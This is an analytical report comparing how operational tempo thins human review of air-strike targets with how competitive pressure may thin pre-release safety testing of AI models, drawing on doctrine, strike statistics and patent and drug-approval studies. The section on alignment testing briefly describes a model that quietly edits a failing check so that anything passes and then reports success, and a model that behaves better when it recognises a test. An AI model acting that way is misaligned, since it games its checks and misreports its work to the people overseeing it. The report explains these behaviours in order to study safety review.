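# How operational tempo erodes human review of air strikes, and what this suggests for AI developers racing to deploy

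## How targets and AI models are approved

Militaries and AI companies both require human review before their riskiest decisions. Before an air strike, military staff check what a building is, who is near it and whether the law of war permits the attack. Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could do serious harm. These reviews take time, and somebody is usually waiting for the result. What happens to a required review when the people waiting want it done faster?

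In war, the pressure for speed comes from operational tempo, the pace at which commanders expect a campaign to find and strike targets. AI developers face pressure from competition, because a company that deploys later than its rivals expects to lose customers, money or influence. Most of the evidence on how haste affects review comes from air campaigns in Kosovo, Lebanon, Gaza, Syria and Iran, and much of it is anonymous testimony that the armed forces concerned dispute. The record at AI developers is shorter. This section describes how the reviews of targets and AI models should work.

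### One target, from nomination to assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual that all the US services share, publicly sets out the American procedure. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that allows for more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which cites documents that Bloomberg had seen. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a business blog's account of the same reporting, says the Pentagon has not released the revision, so this section relies on the 2018 edition.

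Suppose an analyst believes that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rocket parts. The analyst proposes it for attack (a target nomination) and opens an electronic folder where staff gather the intelligence, planning data and legal notes on the site.

The next step is vetting, which means checking that the intelligence behind a nomination is correct and current. Later steps depend on this, since a careful estimate of the damage to a warehouse is worth nothing if the building is really a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the word for one form of the check, an optional referral to the intelligence agencies. It is meant for targets that staff could easily mistake for something else, or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs argue that referring every target would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky ones. The agencies' answer does not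 bind the commander. It serves to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". American doctrine therefore limits this review deliberately, even before a campaign adds time pressure. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a warning, set in bold type in a companion manual, that careless target development can set back the United States and its allies strategically.

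A board then validates the target. Its members ask whether striking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force. A target that passes goes on a list of valid targets, or on a restricted list with conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

Staff also check the warehouse against the no-strike list, a register of places protected by law or the rules of engagement, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US policy for keeping that list. The check can catch only sites that somebody has entered. If the town turned the warehouse into a school some years ago and nobody updated the record, the check won't flag it. Something close to this apparently preceded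 the 2026 strike on a girls' school at Minab in Iran, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*.

A specialist first matches a weapon to the target, because the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike will do to civilians, depends on the weapon used. Trained and certified staff then produce the estimate. The Joint Chiefs do not allow a strike to be approved or rejected on the estimate alone. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

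A military lawyer advises the commander, though not on every file. Cox, a former US military lawyer, wrote in a comment on *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article by the war crimes researcher Elliott, that legal review of each file is good practice when there are enough staff, which is not always the case. Cox had taken part in thousands of such reviews and had very often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed. Cox recalled that raising them had on several occasions averted a mistake that would certainly have caused civilian casualties. This is one person's account from the late years in Afghanistan, when the pace was far slower than in Gaza. It is still a useful example of a review that works, because the lawyer had time to read the file, knew what to look for and spoke to a commander who listened.

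The commander then approves, rejects or amends a ranked draft list of targets. If considerable time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns. Planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours of lead time, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), so even an approved target can change before the strike. During the operation, staff are supposed to confirm the target's identity and location again.

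After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the warehouse, how the weapon performed, what else it hit and whether to attack again. Staff can discover from this assessment that an earlier check failed, which is too late to protect the people in the warehouse but can help staff avoid the same failure when they review the next target.

Several steps can run in parallel, and commanders may depart from the doctrine when they judge the circumstances exceptional. A waiver is a decision to proceed even though a required check is missing or has raised a warning.

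### Targets prepared in advance and targets that turn up

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff research a known target and schedule an attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that arise during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. For example, a missile launcher might drive out of a tunnel and be gone in half an hour. Staff find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage it and assess the result. Sometimes a single aircraft does nearly all of this.

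The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of diligence in deliberate and dynamic targeting but accept less detail in dynamic targeting. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. People have to judge, under time pressure, how much intelligence is enough.

Cox added that only deliberate targets require a formal collateral damage estimate. For a dynamic strike, somebody outside the operations centre does a shortened version, and for an attack in defence of troops nobody has to do one, although the law of war applies throughout. Elliott accepted that urgent cases justify shortcuts. He worried about the label, because calling a target dynamic exempts a force from some checks, and he suspected that many of Israel's first targets in Gaza had not met any test of urgency. The two men were partly arguing about facts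 that neither could see, but their disagreement shows why it matters in any campaign who decides that a target is urgent, and on what grounds.

A target bank is a stored list of targets that staff have researched and vetted before anyone needs them. US regional commands keep such databases for their war plans. Defense One, following the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes an intelligence directorate assembling thousands of possible targets alongside lists of places not to strike. Because staff do this research in peacetime, the military can strike very quickly in the opening days of a war using files that people had months to check. However, each strike uses up an entry, and the remaining entries become outdated over time.

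### What the targeting software does

Several armed forces now use decision-support systems, software that proposes, ranks or describes options and leaves the formal decision to a person. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, these systems take in many kinds of data, generate insights for particular users, let those users build their own displays, automate parts of carrying out a decision, give many people the same picture of the situation and connect to existing systems.

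The American example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. By March 2026 every US combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models search live satellite and drone video and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. An operator can select a box, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, let the operator query the data in plain English.

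There is a serious case for such software. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme that produced Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that reverses the proportion could give a reviewer more time per target. CSIS notes that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison measures output per person, though, and an army can use the time it saves to check targets more closely or to process more of them.

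Israel's Gospel and Lavender are harder to describe, because outsiders know them mainly from press investigations and the army's replies. Gospel recommends buildings, while Lavender concerns people. Elliott infers that Lavender works as a classifier. Staff would specify the attributes of a Hamas member, and the software would find people who fit. Loosely defined attributes would produce loose matches. The Israeli army denies that Lavender is a targeting system. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says the output is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says they sometimes send recommendations back. Intelligence sources who spoke to the press about Gaza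 described the human approval as a rubber stamp.

Official policy leaves the decision to strike with humans. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. None of these statements specifies how long a person must review a target or what that person must be able to see. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not secure human control when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The new American doctrine may also loosen the requirement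 that humans decide. SoftwareSeni interprets it as having commanders supervise recommendations, with a veto, instead of approving each engagement, but this is a secondhand reading of an unpublished text and deserves little weight until the text appears.

### One AI model, from testing to release

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs score well. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, the developer has to find out how it behaves, mostly by testing it before release.

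Some of these tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers often switch off the safeguards to find out the most the model can do. In tests of misuse, the safeguards are on, and people try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse.

Alignment, which is separate from skill, is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. For example, a model asked to fix code that fails an automatic check can repair the code, or it can quietly edit the check so that anything passes and then report success. The check passes either way, but the programmer wanted the code repaired. Alignment testers build situations that tempt a model to cheat, deceive or escape supervision, and they record what it does. A model may recognise a test and behave better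 because of it, so a clean result could mean either that the model is aligned or that it knew it was being tested.

Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR and the UK AI Security Institute, sometimes run their own tests on a model before release, usually for a period and on terms that the developer agrees to. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document about the model's safety tests that it publishes around the time of release.

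A developer decides whether to release a model under its safety framework, a written policy that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a dangerous field until safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what each model requires. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

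Governments have begun to set rules for this process. California requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the European Union's code of practice asks for technical documentation that officials can review, CIO Dive reports. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks such as hacking, weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI says the document also applies in some cases to models that only its own staff use, where the risk is that a model evades the mechanisms for overseeing it. Under both frameworks, OpenAI interprets its own test results, and it can revise either framework. By August 2026 OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

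### What a reviewer cannot confirm

Target analysts and AI model testers often cannot independently confirm what they are approving. An analyst reviewing a warehouse as a target cannot go inside to check it. She has images, intercepts and a record that another agency made, perhaps years ago, and if software proposed the target, she may not be able to work out why. A model tester has the advantage of being able to run the model as often as the schedule allows, but he cannot tell from its weights what it will do in a situation that nobody thought to test.

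Both kinds of review therefore depend on enough time to notice problems, sources of information other than the one that produced the proposal, and a right to refuse. That right is limited, because reviewers can object but can be overruled by someone who also has a campaign to win or a product to ship. In American doctrine, the intelligence agencies can warn against a strike, but the commander may carry it out anyway. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides.

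## What happens to each decision when volume rises

Of the things a reviewer needs in order to catch a mistake, time is the easiest to count. Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a given period, and it limits how many cases an organisation can check to a given depth. The average time per case depends on four numbers:

minutes per case = (reviewers × hours × 60) ÷ (cases × reviewers needed per case)

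In an invented example, a targeting cell has 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, which gives it 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If 50 targets arrive each day and one person checks each, a target gets 288 minutes, or nearly five hours. At 1,000 targets a day, it gets 14.4 minutes. If three people must check every target, such as an intelligence officer, a damage specialist and a lawyer, each has 4.8 minutes per target.

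Most of the review time per target is lost early in the rise in volume. Going from 50 to 100 targets a day cuts the time for each by 144 minutes, while going from 950 to 1,000 cuts it by less than a minute. Staff who already have only a quarter of an hour per target will hardly notice the next 50, so there may be no particular day when anyone can say the review has stopped working.

These figures are upper limits, since reviewers also eat, hand over to the next shift and wait for images to load. They are also averages. If 100 of the 1,000 targets look difficult and get an hour each, the other 900 get a little over nine minutes each. Sorting cases this way makes sense when staff can tell at a glance which ones are difficult, but it fails for the warehouse that became a school, which still looks like an easy case in an outdated file.

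### What an organisation can do when reviewers run short

The cell in the example could refuse the extra work, checking 50 targets as thoroughly as before and leaving 950 in a queue. This would preserve both the rule and the quality of the review, but the delay could mean that the commander loses a target such as a missile launcher that is about to drive away.

A cell could add reviewers, but keeping 288 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day would take 400 people, or 1,200 if each target needs three reviewers. American staff need training and certification before they can estimate collateral damage, so a cell can't find hundreds of them in the first week of a war.

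It could automate some of the steps, and the case for doing so is strong because some of the work is too much for any number of people. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a day of the company's images. A Pentagon official quoted in the same account recalled staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems before Maven put them on one screen. An anonymous official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery said image recognition had made targeting ten times faster, and language models another five times faster.

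Suppose an analyst has 100 minutes and used to spend 97 of them collecting data, the share Maven's founding director gave. If software takes over all the collecting, she can analyse one target for 100 minutes, or about 33 targets for three minutes each. In the second case each target gets as much analysis as before, but if three minutes of analysis lets through one mistake in 50, mistakes rise 33-fold along with the number of targets. Some of the old collecting may also have worked as an informal check, since a person who pulls up an image by hand might notice a playground in it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but cites no count of missed errors that would show whether this is true.

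The remaining options reduce the review itself. Staff can check less per case, for example by opening two sources instead of five. Commanders can lower the standard by accepting weaker intelligence or more expected civilian harm. Someone can also skip the check by using a waiver or calling the target urgent.

Queuing, hiring, automating and checking less can all leave the written rule unchanged. If a rule requires a lawyer to review each file, the lawyer can comply whether they spend an hour or two minutes on each one. If a written standard contains a number, such as a limit on expected civilian deaths, lowering it usually requires someone to change the document. If the document requires only "enough" intelligence, as the American manual in effect does, the standard can fall without an edit. Skipping a required check either breaks the rule or uses an exception in it, and both tend to leave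 a trace.

When volume rises, there is reason to expect reviews to become shallower before queues lengthen or staff are added. Queues annoy commanders and new staff cost money, whereas a shallower review needs no order or budget and leaves the same signatures on the file. The people harmed by shallower reviews are those under the bomb, who have no say in them. An organisation could detect the change by logging how long each file stayed open and what the reviewer looked at.

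### How many targets recent campaigns struck

Real volumes differ between campaigns by much more than a factor of ten. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, compares the totals that the US and Israeli militaries announced in successive wars. The American figure for the first day in Iran comes from Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

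| Campaign and period | Targets struck | Average per day | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, first six months from 2014 | Just over 3,000 | About 16 | US military, in Airwars |
| Gaza, to 1 November 2023 | 11,000 | About 478 | Israeli military; average by Airwars |
| Lebanon, first 24 hours, September 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 | Israeli military, in Airwars |
| Lebanon, later the same week | No total given | 280 | Israeli military, in Airwars |
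| Yemen, 52 days in 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 20 | US military, in Airwars |
| Iran, 12 days in June 2025 | 900 | 75 | Israeli military, in Airwars |
| Iran, US strikes, first 24 hours, 2026 | 1,000 | 1,000 | US military, in Bloomberg |
| Iran, US and Israeli strikes, first four days, 2026 | About 4,000 | About 1,000 | Estimate by Airwars |

All the totals come from the forces that did the bombing. Airwars divided the Gaza total by 23 days. Counting from 7 October gives 25 days and an average of 440, which does not change the comparison. The combined figure for Iran is less certain than the others because Israel announced 500 targets on the first day and Airwars assumed that it kept up the same rate for the next three days.

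A campaign's apparent pace depends on the unit counted, because one target can take several strikes and one strike can release several bombs. In the first days in Iran, Israel announced 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs, while Airwars estimated roughly 2,000 targets. Comparing Israeli bombs in one war with American targets in another could make either campaign look faster. Airwars notes that militaries have no common standard for what to publish.

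Averages also hide the peaks, when there are too few reviewers. Israel's rate in Lebanon fell by more than four-fifths within a week. The United States struck about half of its first 2,000 targets in Iran on the first day, then averaged a little over 300 a day for the next three. Before October 2023, according to Airwars, air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day.

None of these numbers measures how many reviews took place. Staff may have checked a target months before the war, or checked it once before three separate strikes. Reviewers also spend time on nominations they reject, which strike totals don't include. If each reviewer worked a 12-hour shift and spent an hour on each target, an air force would have needed 133 reviewers on the first day in Lebanon and two during the Yemen campaign. An air force could manage 133 reviewers, so a high strike rate is only a reason to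 ask how many people were checking targets, a figure the announcements don't include.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Even if reviewers spend less time on each case, their verdicts might not change, because they may have had more time than they needed. The best evidence comes from an office where researchers could see over a million files and the decision on each.

A US patent examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions that resemble it, and grants or rejects the patent. The patent office allots hours for this based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15 percent, because senior examiners are expected to work faster. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, the allowance falls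 from 19.7 hours to 10.2 between the same grades.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, using data on about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not be getting better inventions.

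The grant rate rose with each promotion, by 3.8 percentage points when an examiner moved from grade 7 to grade 9 and by a total of 18.6 points by grade 14. The office's overall grant rate was 68 percent. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of experience, the increase to grade 14 was 10.3 points. Promoted examiners also searched less for prior art and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents.

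Promotion changes more than the time examiners have, and the study addresses most of the obvious alternative explanations for higher grant rates. Higher pay is a poor explanation because examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing hours, and their grant rates don't rise with those raises. Long service doesn't explain the increase either. Examiners who stayed at grade 14 for nine years or more ended up with grant rates over 5 points lower than when they arrived, perhaps because they had been learning to find grounds for rejection all along, but each promotion had taken away the time to use them. Reduced supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own work, so less oversight could account for part of the increase there. It can't account for the increases at lower grades, where oversight stayed the same, although most examiners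 pass through those grades within a year and the estimates rely on the slower ones.

To check whether the extra patents were mistakes, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar criteria and spend more on each application. Inventions that examiners approved after a promotion cut their review time were less likely to win patents abroad. A review in Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, adds that rejections by hurried examiners were no more likely to be appealed. Haste therefore seems to have produced wrong grants without a matching number of wrong rejections. The review also reports the researchers' later estimate that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent processing and litigation.

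The errors tend to be wrongful grants because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting it has to grant it. An examiner needs time to find a reason but almost none to grant the application.

The effect of haste on a targeting decision would depend on what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. If a nomination goes ahead unless somebody objects, less time means more strikes on the wrong places, but if it must wait until somebody has positively confirmed it, the queue grows instead. Two forces with the same staff and software could therefore respond quite differently to the same surge in nominations.

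The size of the effect does not carry over to air strikes, because patent examiners lost only some of the tens of hours they had per file and were not working in combat. Still, their verdicts shifted even though they had a full working day or more to spend on each one.

### Drug approvals near a deadline

Drug approval resembles targeting in that a wrong approval can kill people, but the evidence on haste is more disputed. In 1992 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and fees from drug companies to pay for more staff. The agency had six months to review priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for most others.

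Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before these deadlines, and that these drugs more often had safety problems once patients were taking them. FDA officials disputed the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) then examined 337 new drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, the company's record and the year.

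Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Both estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals.

The suggested mechanism is that reviewers rush the last steps. They word the label and consult outside advisers late in a review, and FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines left too little time for either. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that a missed deadline is visible at once and can cost the agency funding, whereas the harm from a poor approval appears years later, if anyone traces it at all. A targeting staff faces a similar imbalance, since the commander sees the number of strikes the same day.

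Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reported, in *Time Enough for Safety*, clear errors in the data behind this result and obvious factors missing from the analysis. After they corrected the errors and added the missing factors, the link between time constraints and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also challenged the 2008 paper and so was not neutral, but that has no bearing on whether the data contained errors.

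Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), who cite these challenges in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that 18.64 percent came in December, compared with the 8.3 percent expected from an even spread. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia. Regulators seem to have been finishing pending work before these dates, though the researchers knew of no country that formally judges its regulators on output by the end of the calendar year.

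The drugs approved in these surges later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were saving their hardest cases for December and whether companies were timing their applications for then, and found no sign of either. They roughly estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. That range is uncertain because reports of side effects depend on how many people take a drug and on who bothers to report. The researchers also could not see when regulators rejected drugs, so they can't say whether rushing in December led to more rejections too. They concede that if regulators are too cautious the rest of the year, a laxer December might do some good.

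The drug studies make it plausible that deadline pressure lets dangerous products through, but they don't establish how large the effect is. The patent study is stronger evidence because it has far more cases and follows the same reviewers over time.

### Trusting the machine and running out of time

Even without time pressure, a reviewer may quickly approve a target nominated by software because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is the better guide. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By that account, the ship's combat system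 had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether soldiers are especially prone to automation bias. In May 2025 they ran an online experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison was about the same age and had been to university.

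Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation. The experimenters told them it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

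In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in trials with wrong advice, the public followed it 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjusting for background. The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to well-tested sources, switching nearly twice as often for them as for untested ones, and it made little difference to them whether the source was human or a machine.

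Algorithm aversion hardly differed between the two groups, occurring in 45.1 percent of trials for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted anyone who didn't switch after correct advice as rejecting it, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

The automation bias result is encouraging for armies, but there are reasons not to rely on it heavily. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is about what guessing would give, so the public had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remains after a statistical adjustment that includes practice scores, but the result would be more convincing if both groups had been able to do the task. The cadets also had more schooling in AI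 and took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. And they were students earning a little course credit, without a queue of targets or a commander waiting.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of haste. The harder rounds changed the time limit, which was 10 or 7 seconds, and also hid more of the aircraft from view, so nobody can separate the two effects. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds for the main comparison.

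Time pressure and automation bias can leave the same record. Consider two hypothetical reviewers who each approve a nomination after 30 seconds. The first doubts the identification and would like to see last week's images, but she has 300 more nominations waiting and no time to look. The second has an empty queue but sees no point in opening the images because the software has been right all week. In both cases, the log records a machine's proposal followed 30 seconds later by a human approval. The press reported 20-second checks in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong. Even if the accounts were right, the length of the checks alone would not show whether time pressure or automation bias was the cause.

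Giving both reviewers an hour would tell them apart, because only the first would use it. Another test is to mix in nominations from human analysts. Time pressure should make reviewers approve those hastily too, whereas automation bias should make them approve machine nominations more readily than human ones, even on a quiet day. An armed force could run both tests on old cases whose outcomes it knows.

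Time pressure and automation bias probably reinforce each other. A reviewer with five minutes for a target may have time to read only the machine's summary. Better software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 200 nominations and found them all sound has real evidence that the software is reliable, and will look less closely at the next one.

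The remedies also differ. More reviewers or fewer targets would help the first reviewer but not the second, who needs training or a screen that makes him look at the evidence before it shows him the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues add a case that neither remedy would fix, in which staff have standing instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A reviewer who approves in half a minute may then be doing what her superiors asked.

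## When the list of vetted targets runs out

The surge of nominations that leaves a reviewer with half a minute often starts when an air force has used up its target bank. How soon that happens depends on the size of the bank and on how fast staff can refill it:

days until the bank is empty = targets in the bank ÷ (targets struck per day − new targets vetted per day)

Suppose an air force has 2,000 vetted targets and strikes 500 a day, while its analysts can vet 100 new ones a day. It will run out of vetted targets after five days. On the sixth day, the commander can either cut strikes to the 100 targets the analysts can vet or ask them for 500. If he asks for 500, the analysts will have a fifth of the usual time for each new target.

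Real numbers can be more lopsided than that. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), an investigation based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, quotes the remark. At that rate, the army would create 500 targets in ten years. The army said it bombed 2,687 targets, or about 537 a day, in the first five days of the war that began in October 2023.

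### Kosovo and the Chinese embassy

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in March 1999, hoping to finish in a few days, but the campaign lasted 78. In *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a history written for the US Air Force at the research institute RAND, Lambeth (2001) found that the alliance had no smoothly running procedure for developing and reviewing targets until late April. When the quick victory didn't come, staff began a "frenetic rush" for more nominations that NATO's political leaders would approve quickly and easily. These weren't necessarily the targets whose loss would hurt Yugoslavia most, and Lambeth found little consistent strategy behind the choices.

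On the night of 7 May an American crew bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the army. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, went through the error step by step in his testimony to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*.

The CIA had a street address for the directorate, but bombers need coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer took three maps, none of which showed the building, and estimated its position with a land navigation technique that soldiers use to locate distant objects. The technique gives only an approximate position, and the officer chose a building about 300 metres from the right one.

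The CIA then reviewed the nomination in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file carried no warning about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. A database check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that a mapping analyst had entered, so it could not reveal that both were wrong. According to the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, planners estimating collateral damage noticed a sports facility nearby and scheduled the attack for midnight so that nobody would be in it. But every database that listed the embassy still had it at its old address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building several times, but the planners consulted none of them.

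Answering questions after Tenet's testimony, Hamre said that the nomination did not get a review it should have had in Washington. The CIA had sent the file to the Pentagon and the European Command at the same time. The package that came forward from the field looked complete, and people took it at face value. In his prepared statement in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) also said that the officials who approve targets do not normally question where a target is and assume somebody has already settled that.

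Tenet refused to blame the mistake on time pressure, telling Congress that the agency would not hide behind such excuses. Representative Julian Dixon contrasted a pilot under fire, who has a split second to decide, with planners who misidentify a building over weeks. About three weeks passed between the work on the maps and the strike. Another month of the same procedure would probably have changed nothing, because no step required anyone to ask about the method.

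Haste does help explain why the CIA was nominating a building at all. The agency usually advised on kinds of targets or commented on ones the military had chosen. In March the command told the CIA that it was looking for targets, and Hamre confirmed to Dixon that planners had been trying to find additional ones. The file on this building was the first that the CIA had proposed and assembled entirely by itself, and the agency had no written guidelines for doing so.

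Time also ran short in the last days before the strike. A CIA officer who was not working on the target came across the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and found information that evening that tended to confirm his memory, but he left for two days of training before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list and called again, but the aircraft was already on its way. A few more days might have saved the embassy, but only because he had happened to see the nomination.

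Tenet also said that the intelligence agencies had for too long moved people from maintaining basic databases to supporting current operations, and that database work was often the first thing they cut when resources were tight. By his account, years of urgent work elsewhere had weakened the check before the war started.

The rest of the campaign gives little sign that the rush had broken vetting in general. NATO attacked just over 900 targets, about 12 a day, and Hamre knew of only one that planners had misidentified while developing the file. He counted 30 incidents of unintended damage. In ten, the bomb hit the right target but also killed civilians there, and he had not yet established the cause of 14 others. The count may also be incomplete, because a government complains within hours when its embassy is bombed, but a strike on the wrong office block might have gone unreported.

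### How Israel ran out of targets in earlier wars

Intelligence officers who served in earlier operations in Gaza told +972 Magazine that Israel's air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. +972 also collected the total number of targets struck in each campaign up to November 2023. The last row of the table subtracts +972's November 2023 figure from the roughly 32,000 targets struck from the air by 2 April 2024, according to the Israel Defense Forces' tally, *Operational Targets* (2024).

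| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| 11 November 2023 to 2 April 2024 | About 17,000 | 144 | 118 |

Running out of vetted targets had limited the earlier campaigns, intentionally or not. In 2019 the army created a Targets Administrative Division to remove that limit, with hundreds of officers and soldiers who use AI to produce targets. Kochavi said that the division's system generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war. Early in 2023 a senior officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that, for the first time, the army could generate targets faster than it attacked them.

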